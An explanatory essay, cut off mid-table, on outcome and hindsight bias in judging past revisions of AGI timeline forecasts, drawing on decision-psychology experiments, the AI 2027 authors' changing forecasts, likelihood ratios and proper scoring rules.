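# Outcome bias in judging past changes to AI timelines

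## What it means to judge a past change in AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestone people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as human experts at nearly all cognitive work. After 2020, a number of forecasters moved their expected date for AGI much closer, in some cases by decades, while others who saw the same developments did not. Short-timeline forecasters gave AGI a substantial chance of arriving within about a decade. Skeptics held that it was much further off, or that current methods would not get there. People now praise or blame both groups according to how AI progress looks in a given month. This is a poor way to judge them, because a forecaster in 2021 could use only the information available in 2021.

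### What a timeline contains

Newspapers like to report a timeline as a year. A careful forecaster has a spread of probabilities. Suppose someone at the start of 2025 gave AGI these chances:

| Period | Chance AGI arrives in this period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 7% | 10% |
| 2027 | 12% | 22% |
| 2028 | 10% | 32% |
| 2029 | 8% | 40% |
| 2030 | 6% | 46% |
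| 2031 | 5% | 51% |
| 2032–2040 | 24% | 75% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 87% |
| After 2060, or never | 13% | |

This forecaster's modal (single most likely) year for AGI is 2027, but they think it 78% likely that 2027 will end without AGI. Their median date, by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, is late in 2031, and a quarter of the probability lies beyond 2040. A reporter could give either 2027 or 2031 as the forecaster's date, and readers who saw both could think the forecaster had changed their mind. Newspapers made roughly that mistake with the scenario *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026 by the same people who wrote the scenario.

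An update is a change in such a forecast made in response to evidence. Some updates are nearly automatic. If 2025 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else, they must reassign the 3% they gave that year. Spreading it proportionally over the later periods moves the median from late 2031 to early 2032, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about how AI works or how fast it is progressing.

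Forecasts can move later as well as earlier, and larger changes need stronger reasons. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had a median of about 2060 in 2021. By July 2022 it was about 2050, because AI had done much better than Lifland expected on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). In January 2024 it was recorded as 2038, but Lifland no longer remembers the exact reason for that change. It was down to 2031 by April 2025, then rose to 2033 that July, partly because the *AI 2027* group had corrected errors in its forecasting model. Someone who sees the same benchmark results and keeps their forecast unchanged has also made a decision about that evidence, which should be judged in the same way.

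### Three questions that people run together

"Was she right to shorten her timelines?" can mean at least three things: whether the forecast came true, whether the probability was sensible, or whether the evidence at the time justified the change.

A forecast such as "AGI by the end of 2026" can be true, false or undecided depending on what the forecaster meant by AGI. In September 2026, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI had said AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with the model Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Astra that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford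 had already announced AGI's arrival in 2023, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before companies took up the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less reading and computing power than today's models do. A distribution like the one in the table also cannot simply come true or fail. If 2027 ends without AGI, that is what the forecaster thought would probably happen.

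One event provides little evidence about whether a probability was set at a sensible level. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen.

Whether the change was justified depends on the step from the old number to the new one, and that step can be reasonable even when the old number was not. Suppose someone in 2019 gave AGI by 2035 a chance of one in a thousand, for no good reason, and raised it to one in a hundred after seeing GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The tenfold increase may have been a good response to GPT-3 even if one in a hundred was still far too low. A person can also reach a reasonable number for a poor reason, such as that everyone at the office has moved to it. Lifland attributes a move from 2038 to 2035, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending a lot of time around people with shorter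 timelines. Their views were evidence if they knew things Lifland did not, but much weaker evidence if they were merely numerous and confident, and an outside observer can't tell which was the case.

### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and resulting

Three terms describe what goes wrong when people judge a forecast after the event, and one example can show how they differ. Suppose that early in 2025 a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2026. That forecast would have been bold, because in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054, according to the AI writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September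 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Hindsight bias means seeing an event, once it is known, as more predictable than it was, or misremembering one's own forecast as closer to the outcome. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 thought Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of winning the presidency, and who concludes after his victory that the chance had been at least 80%. The paper distinguishes between believing that "I said it would happen", that it had to happen, and that "I knew it would happen". In the mathematics example, the forecaster might honestly recall having said 50%. An onlooker might feel that a proof was bound to come with so much money and computing power. In each case, somebody's idea of the earlier probability has changed.

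Outcome bias means rating a decision or forecast as better or worse because of how things turned out, beyond what the result tells us about its quality. It can affect a judge whose estimate of the probability has not shifted at all. Suppose an onlooker has the 30% in writing and agrees that the evidence of early 2025 supported about that figure. This person still thinks more highly of the forecaster than they would have if no proof had appeared. The bias can also run the other way, so that they think less highly of the forecaster for putting 70% on the wrong side. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested for this direct effect by telling people the odds the decision maker had faced, and found it. They point out that outside the laboratory, hindsight bias and outcome bias can work together and do more damage than either alone.

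Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. Annie Duke, a former professional player who studied psychology, popularized the term. In Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she describes it as drawing "too tight a relationship" between the quality of an outcome and the quality of a decision. Resulting is largely the same mistake as outcome bias, seen as a habit. In the mathematics example, someone who does this judges the 30% by the fact that the proof came, without asking what the 30% was based on.

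Duke's comparison of chess and poker helps show when judging a decision by its outcome does harm. A chess player who loses can be fairly sure they made a bad move somewhere and can look for it, whereas a poker player can play a hand perfectly and still lose. Outcomes are also more informative when they repeat. Fifteen car accidents in a year are much better evidence about someone's driving than one accident is. Forecasting AGI timelines is more like poker, because the forecaster cannot see most of the relevant facts and AGI will arrive for the first time only once.

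Baron and Hershey allow that someone judging a decision without knowing what the decision maker knew may still reasonably treat the outcome as a clue to it. They also quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who describes a decision as a bet, to be rated by its stakes and its odds. Somebody who changed careers over a 10% chance of AGI within ten years may have decided well because the stakes were so high, but those stakes have no bearing on whether 10% was a good forecast.

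### Good and bad reasoning, good and bad results

Farnam Street's *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Decisions* lays out a grid of the four ways that good or bad reasoning can combine with a good or bad result. The grid also applies to forecasts. Suppose Alice and Bob both raise their estimate of the chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2026 from 20% to 60%. Alice does so after checking several years of results from successive models and thinking about what might stop the trend, and Bob after watching one impressive demonstration.

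| | The milestone arrives | The milestone does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, who checked the trend | Good reasoning, good result | Good reasoning, bad result; a well-judged 60% still misses four times in ten |
| Bob, who watched the demonstration | Bad reasoning, good result; Bob got lucky | Bad reasoning, bad result |

Alice and Bob gave the same numbers for different reasons, so they will get the same score on any measure that uses only the numbers, however the milestone turns out. Farnam Street regards bad reasoning with a good result as perhaps the worst of the four positions, because the lucky person concludes that the success was deserved and keeps reasoning the same way. A public forecaster's audience may conclude the same thing. The grid applies equally well to a skeptic who stayed at 20%, since there were both careful and lazy reasons for staying.

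### The standard for a rational update

An update is rational if its direction and size fall within what the ex ante evidence supported, meaning what the forecaster knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making the forecast. Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries sets a similar standard, allowing a court to judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted. Their example is a doctor who missed a tumor on an X-ray that looked fine to the naked eye. A second doctor, who has a later X-ray on which the tumor is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it. The later X-ray is very useful for treating the patient now, but it doesn't show what the first doctor could see at the time. Similarly, anyone who reads the AI news of 2026 should let it change their forecast for 2030, but it does not follow that a skeptic in 2021 should have expected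 that news.

The size of a change in a forecast matters as much as its direction. Suppose the evidence in some year supported raising the probability of a milestone from 20% to somewhere between 30% and 50%. One forecaster moves to 40%, another ignores the evidence and stays at 20%, and a third overshoots badly and moves to 90%. If we judge only by the outcome, the forecaster at 90% looks best when the milestone arrives, and the one at 20% looks best when it doesn't. The one at 40% comes second both times, despite being the only one who handled the evidence properly.

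Todd's review of his own forecasts shows how the ex ante standard applies. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and gave figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. Several of those figures turned out too low. One reason was that AI had been improving faster since 2024 and nobody could tell whether this would last, so Todd often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another was that Todd misread benchmark scores, not fully grasping that on the kind of curve they follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd calls both of these mistakes. By the ex ante standard, only the misreading clearly was one, because a careful person could have read the scores correctly in March 2025. Settling halfway was defensible given the uncertainty about the trend.

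The standard uses a range because evidence about AGI seldom supports a single number. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland built a forecasting model together and had the same data, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Part of such a gap comes from people's different starting assumptions, and part comes from how far they trust a model. In April 2025, two versions of the group's earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman AI programmer, while Lifland said 2030, partly in case the model was wrong or had left something out. People also differ in how much they discount each other's opinions. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people drawn to AI safety already leaned toward short timelines, which is a fair reason to give their opinions less weight, though it is unclear how much less.

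Even with a range this loose, some forecasters fail. A forecaster fails by moving in the wrong direction, by making a large move without new evidence or argument, or by never looking at results that a few minutes' search would have found. Two careful people who disagree will often both meet the standard, and in those cases we should judge both to have been reasonable.

### Where things stand in December 2026

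AI has progressed faster than nearly all forecasters expected. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. This forecast was more bullish than most, but the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026.

Most of the dates that forecasters gave for AGI are still in the future. The newest forecasts from the *AI 2027* group are among the shortest anywhere. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They give chances of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028, so even they leave at least 35% for 2028 or later. Today's judgments about who was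 right about AGI are therefore based on interim news, such as benchmark scores, company revenues and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Interim news is evidence about when AGI will come, but it can favor earlier dates at one time and later dates at another. Kokotajlo's median for AGI dropped from 2029 to 2027 during 2022. In November 2025 he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, and was saying "around 2030". In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for the automation of programming had moved about a year and a half closer, from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November 2026 the group again expected the decisive step in 2027. Anyone judging his 2022 update by the news would have called it rash in November 2025 and far-sighted a year later, even though the evidence he had in 2022 was the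 same.

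## How knowing the result changes people's judgments

Kokotajlo's 2022 update looked rash or far-sighted depending on the month, and psychologists can reproduce this effect in a laboratory. They describe the same decision and the same evidence for it to every participant, vary only the outcome, and compare how participants rate the decision. Any systematic difference in the ratings must come from the outcome.

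### Decisions that turned out well or badly

Baron and Hershey tested students for outcome bias in five experiments. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The students rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and Baron and Hershey reminded them to judge the thinking behind it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew about the 8% risk in both versions.

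The first four experiments all used rating scales:

| Experiment | Students | What they rated | Scale | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
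| 4 | 25 of the same students | The physician's future competence | 0 to 100 | 3.4 |

These gaps run from about 3% to about 17% of the scale, so knowing the result shifted most ratings slightly and seldom reversed them. In the first experiment, students gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time, rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, and rated the failed version higher 9% of the time. But each student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is.

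The gambles are the clearest test because the students had no reason to suspect that the decision maker knew something they didn't. In one, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. The students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the certain $200 lower when the gamble would have won (9.3) than when it would have lost (15.1). A skeptic who kept long AGI timelines is in a similar position to the man who took the $200, because observers can compare that decision with how the rejected forecast turned out.

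In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to remove every good reason for taking the result into account. The physician only advised on the operation, which other staff carried out, and had no more relevant information than the students. When the patient had done well, students still predicted that the physician would be slightly more competent in future.

The fifth experiment included a case in which the unlucky person had made the better decision. Students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the known one. The first card gave some evidence about the unknown deck's mix, so switching made more sense after a loss than after a win. Yet of the 29 students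 who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had rated the successful cases higher. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey counted a rating only if the student had said that outcomes should not affect it, and the bias was still there.

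### The 2023 replication

Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the first experiment with 692 people recruited online, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. They used only the heart case, and varied whether the physician or the patient made the decision and whether the operation succeeded or failed. Each participant saw one of the four versions, which is closer to ordinary life, where we see a decision turn out only one way.

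The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By that measure, the gap was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. Part of the increase probably comes from the change in design, since nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. Before rating the decision, participants also had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, and Aiyer and colleagues suggest that this widened the gap by drawing attention to the result.

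The participants differed greatly from the 1988 students on whether outcomes should count. Only 44 of 705 said they should not take the outcome into account. Even those 44 rated the decision higher after a success, with a *d* of 0.64, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. The 1988 students had seen the same cases with opposite endings, which may have made it obvious that the ending was irrelevant. Someone who reads about one forecaster and one result has no such comparison. Much of the public may therefore judge forecasters by results on principle, and pointing this out will not persuade them to stop.

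### How the past comes to look predictable

Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds, but in most real cases nobody does, and learning the result can also change what we think the odds were. This effect is called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started research on it.

In a study by Fischhoff, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence stating that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Students who read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of victory, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. Being told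 that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds, which would raise a 20% chance to 33%. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

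Some increase can be rational, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the reported outcome should have made no difference. In the first, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, yet reporting an outcome still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points. In the second, they had to guess what students who did not know the ending had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. Someone in 2026 who asks what a sensible person in 2021 would have expected of AI faces much the same task as the second group.

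Students in the first experiment also judged how relevant each fact in the passage was. Those who read that the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought this mattered much less. So knowing the result changed which evidence looked important as well as how likely the outcome seemed. Similarly, after an AI breakthrough, people may think everybody should have been watching the benchmark that pointed toward it, and may forget the benchmarks that didn't predict anything.

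People's memories of their own forecasts shift too. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China (such as whether he would meet Mao at least once) or of his trip to the Soviet Union. After the trip, without warning, they asked the same students to recall their numbers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students erred mostly by recalling higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% in the groups asked about two weeks after forecasting and 84% in the groups asked after three months or more.

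The effect was weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered giving these events lower probabilities than they had, which is not far from chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something fails to occur. If that holds for AI, a breakthrough will distort people's memories more than a quiet year will. After a breakthrough, skeptics might remember being less skeptical than they were, while people who expected a milestone that never came would remember their forecasts fairly accurately.

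The students' original forecasts were mostly well calibrated, except for unlikely events. As far as the students knew, about 10% of the events they had called impossible happened. But in the forecasts they remembered making, almost none of the unlikely events had happened, so they could no longer see that they had been too confident in ruling such events out.

### How large hindsight bias usually is

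Two meta-analyses found effects of similar size. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of *d* = 0.39. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small and which converts to a *d* of about 0.35. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.39 means that a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing it had no effect.

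Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference between the groups, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled every comparison. Hindsight bias is probably real, given how many other experiments have found it, but it can't be assumed to have a large effect on any particular judge.

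### Courts, coaches and reviewers

A modest average shift can still reverse a verdict when the judge has to say yes or no. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) showed this with an invented case about a drawbridge in Duluth. A winter bridge operator would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Witnesses testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, that it had never risen as high as the new bridge, and that ice or a loose boat might get stuck underneath and dam the water.

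Of the 76 participants, all Stanford students, 25 heard this at a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Six (24%) said yes. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after the city had hired nobody and a flood had ruined a bakery's property. They were told to use the probability at the time of the city's decision. Even so, 29 (57%) held the city liable for negligence, though it had made the same choice as three quarters of the first group. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that a trial, unlike a hearing, encourages people to assign blame, which may account for some of the difference. The participants also decided individually, whereas a real jury would have discussed the case.

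Unlike students reading about invented cases, basketball coaches have something at stake and know exactly why they chose a strategy. *Sticking with what (barely) worked*, a field study by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) that Aiyer and colleagues cite, found that coaches were still more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative. A team that loses by one point has played about as well as a team that wins by one, so the coach learns almost the same thing about the strategy from either game. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a milestone by December and sees it arrive in January has a miss on their record, but has learned almost nothing about their method that they wouldn't have learned from a hit.

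Knowing the result also influences people who judge reasoning professionally. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent peer reviewers at academic journals two versions of an invented manuscript that differed only in the results. More reviewers recommended publishing the version that reported an effect than the version that reported none.

### Why results have this effect

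Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which can operate together. One is that people who can't remember an old forecast reconstruct it. Fischhoff and Beyth think these people start from how likely the event seems now and adjust toward how likely it must have seemed then, usually not far enough. That would explain why the students' errors were more common after several months, when fewer of them could have remembered their forecasts.

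People may rebuild their memories of past estimates as a side effect of learning. Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*, followed up an experiment in which people made estimates about a set of objects and later learned some of the true values. Their memories of their own estimates moved toward the truth even when they had learned only about *other* objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved. If the same holds for AI, a person who has followed the field closely since 2021 may remember their earlier AGI forecast as closer to today's view than it was because they have learned a lot since, even before the forecast has been proved right or wrong.

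Knowing the result also makes it seem increasingly inevitable, which Fischhoff calls "creeping determinism". People try to make a coherent story out of what they know, so once they know the ending, they fit the earlier facts to it. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backward from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gone wrong. A history of AI that runs from GPT-3 to today's models has the same problem if it leaves out the approaches that looked equally promising in 2020 but made little progress.

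Baron and Hershey found the bias even when people knew the odds, so it needs another explanation. They think people learn early that bad results are a sign of bad decisions. This is often a good rule, but people keep using it when they already have all the information the result could give them. A few of the students they tested treated luck as a skill. One wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician "has good luck with his decisions". Baron and Hershey also tested whether a result draws attention to the arguments on its side, as a death draws attention to the risk of surgery. They found this in some kinds of case but not others, and concluded that it could explain only part of the bias.

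### What reduces the bias

Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts to reduce hindsight bias and found that warning people about it, urging them to try harder, and paying them for unbiased answers had all failed. Asking people to consider how things could have turned out differently has worked somewhat better. In the successful experiments, people had to state reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or list facts that supported it. In one version of Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial, the judge only asked participants to think of other outcomes, and 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% without the request. Someone judging a forecaster would therefore do better to write down reasons for expecting the opposite outcome, because briefly thinking about it is unlikely to help.

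Judging a short-timeline forecaster alongside a skeptic who reasoned equally well may not reduce outcome bias, and could increase it. In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), Sezer, Zhang and colleagues asked participants to judge people whose good intentions had led to bad results, or whose bad intentions had led to good ones. Participants who judged two such people together gave more weight to the results than participants who judged them separately. Drawing attention to the intentions before participants rated anyone helped. Baron and Hershey's students saw the same decision with both endings, spread out among other cases, and still showed the bias. For forecasts, the nearest equivalent to looking at intentions first is to read and grade the original reasoning before looking up what happened.

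The surest method is to keep the result from the judge. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to have one jury decide on negligence without knowing that an accident occurred. They think this may be the only complete cure, though it would be very hard to carry out. Some academic journals similarly review a study's plan before its results exist. A well-informed person can't forget the last five years of AI, but could still grade an obscure benchmark forecast without checking how it came out.

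Another approach is to change what forecasters have to answer for. Judging them on how they reason might discourage them from gambling on a lucky hit or staying close to the consensus, as they might if they expected to be judged on results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned people in a forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their results or both. People who had to answer for results forecast more accurately than people who had to answer only for process. This is a serious objection to ignoring results entirely. However, many of the tournament's questions came due within months, so forecasters could use their results to gauge their skill and learn. A forecaster of AGI may wait decades for a single result. The experiment also measured forecasting accuracy and did not test whether either rule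 leads observers to judge forecasters more fairly.

### How far this applies to AI timelines

None of these experiments used AI timelines, so applying their results to AGI forecasts is an inference. The inference is strongest for single milestones with a date and a clear test, such as a benchmark score by the end of a year. Forecasts of these resemble forecasts of Nixon's meeting with Mao, because somebody gives a probability, the event happens or doesn't, and people then look back on the forecast.

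AGI is a harder case because people still disagree about whether it has arrived, whereas the studies used definite outcomes, such as whether a patient lived or the British won. People rely instead on news about AI progress, which keeps changing. Fischhoff's students believed whichever ending they had read and found it more predictable, which suggests that observers of AI would find a slowdown predictable during a slow year and a boom predictable during a fast one. But each student read only one ending for any event. People who have seen the news change direction several times might become more cautious about deciding who was right, or might just follow the latest news.

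The longest gap between forecast and recall in the Nixon study was about eight months, while a forecast from 2021 is now five years old. If memory keeps getting worse, people's recollections of their timelines could be much less accurate than the students' were. But many AI forecasters put their numbers in writing. A written record corrects the memory of the number, though it doesn't show how uncertain the evidence felt at the time.

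Observers of AI also tend to have a side, unlike most participants in these experiments. Aiyer and colleagues cite Mackie and Ahn (1998), who found that good outcomes improved people's opinion of their own group but bad outcomes did not lower it. If AI's factions behave the same way, each will take credit for its correct predictions and explain away its incorrect ones. Experience might counteract this, since Aiyer and colleagues also cite a study in which more senior people in medicine showed less outcome bias.

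A direct test on AI forecasts would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask people who published timelines in 2021 or 2022 to write down their forecasts from memory, then compare the answers with the published numbers. To test outcome bias, they could show people an old forecast about a little-known benchmark, with the reasoning behind it, and tell half of them that it came true and the other half that it missed.

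## How much a result can say about the forecaster

People tend to give results too much weight, but giving them none is also a mistake. American judges disagreed over a version of this problem in *Sherrod v. Berry*, where a police officer shot and killed a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if going for a gun, but other witnesses disputed this. A majority of the appeals court held that it was irrelevant that the driver was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it before firing. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) argues that courts should consider such facts more often than they do. In Wittlin's account, an outcome is evidence to the extent that it would be more likely if one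 side's story were true than if the other's were. An unarmed man has less reason to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the missing weapon counts somewhat against the officer's story.

### Two forecasts and one result

We can also use Wittlin's test to work out how much a result should favor one forecaster over another. Suppose A gave AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and B gave it 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in A's favor, because A gave that result five times the probability B did. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1.8 to 1 in B's favor, because B gave that result 90% and A gave it 50%.

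A judge also needs a starting opinion. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the judge multiplies the odds held before the result by the likelihood ratio. A judge who starts at even odds between the two forecasts ends at 5 to 1 for A if AGI arrives, a probability of 5/6, or 83%. If AGI doesn't arrive, the judge ends at 1.8 to 1 for B, or 64%. A judge who starts out thinking B is four times as likely as A to have the right figure ends at only 5 to 4 for A after an arrival, or 56%. These percentages assume that either A or B had the right figure. If the right figure was 25%, the ratios still show which forecast did better, but neither forecaster was right.

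B can lose much more of a judge's confidence than A can, but B is less likely to lose any. A judge who starts out equally confident in A and B should give AGI by 2030 a probability of 30%, halfway between the two forecasts. The judge's confidence in A therefore has a 30% chance of rising from 50% to 83% and a 70% chance of falling to 36%. These average out to 50%, so the larger possible loss is not unfair to B.

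The deadline is still about four years away, and the time that has passed so far provides very little evidence. Suppose A had put 15 of those 50 percentage points before the end of 2026, and B had put 2 of the 10 there. If 2026 ends without AGI, that favors B by 98 to 85, so a judge who started at even odds between them would move to about 54% for B.

Several results together can give much stronger evidence about the forecasters, because the ratios multiply. If A had given each of three unrelated milestones a 50% chance, B had given each 10%, and none arrived, the results would favor B by 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8, or nearly 6 to 1. But AI milestones are usually related. One better model can pass five benchmarks in the same week, and those five results may be little more evidence than one.

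### Whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists

One real question of this kind, from a 2022 forecasting tournament, is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The question is still open. Superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

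If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favor the experts 9 to 1, and a judge who started at even odds should be 90% confident in the experts' figure. If he doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, and the same judge should be 52% confident in the superforecasters' figure. It would take about 26 unrelated questions with these same forecasts, all ending in "no", to support the superforecasters as strongly as a single "yes" would support the experts. So if 2030 passes without a statement from Bostrom, that will be too little evidence to declare that the superforecasters have won.

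The wording also makes a "yes" harder to interpret. The forecasters had to predict both what AI could do and what Bostrom would be willing to call it. A superforecaster might have said 1% because they expected slow progress, or because they thought a philosopher would avoid such a definite statement. A "yes" would count against both reasons without showing which was wrong. The percentages also describe groups, so they reveal little about how any one member was thinking.

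### A better number from worse reasoning

A likelihood ratio compares forecasters' probabilities, not how they reached them, so a dogmatist can score well. Suppose one forecaster works through the evidence on some milestone and gives it 30%. Another is certain that AI always beats expectations and gives it 95% without looking at any evidence. If the milestone arrives, the result favors the dogmatist by 95 to 30, a little over 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favors the careful forecaster by 70 to 5, or 14 to 1. Even if the evidence supported exactly 30%, the dogmatist would have a 30% chance of coming out ahead.

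When the milestone arrives, a judge who knows that the evidence supported 30% should conclude nothing about the dogmatist's reasoning, because the milestone was equally likely to arrive however the dogmatist had reasoned. The 3 to 1 ratio suggests that somebody with better information than either of them would have given a high number. But it can't show that the dogmatist had that information, or had any reason for saying 95%. We can learn about someone's reasoning from a result only to the extent that we are unsure what they knew or what their evidence supported.

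### Scoring rules and calibration

Forecasting tournaments usually score forecasts against results using proper scoring rules, under which forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives, the careful forecaster's 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores nearer to zero are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.30 = −1.20 if the milestone arrives.

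| Forecast | Brier, milestone arrives | Brier, it doesn't | Logarithmic, milestone arrives | Logarithmic, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Dogmatist, 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

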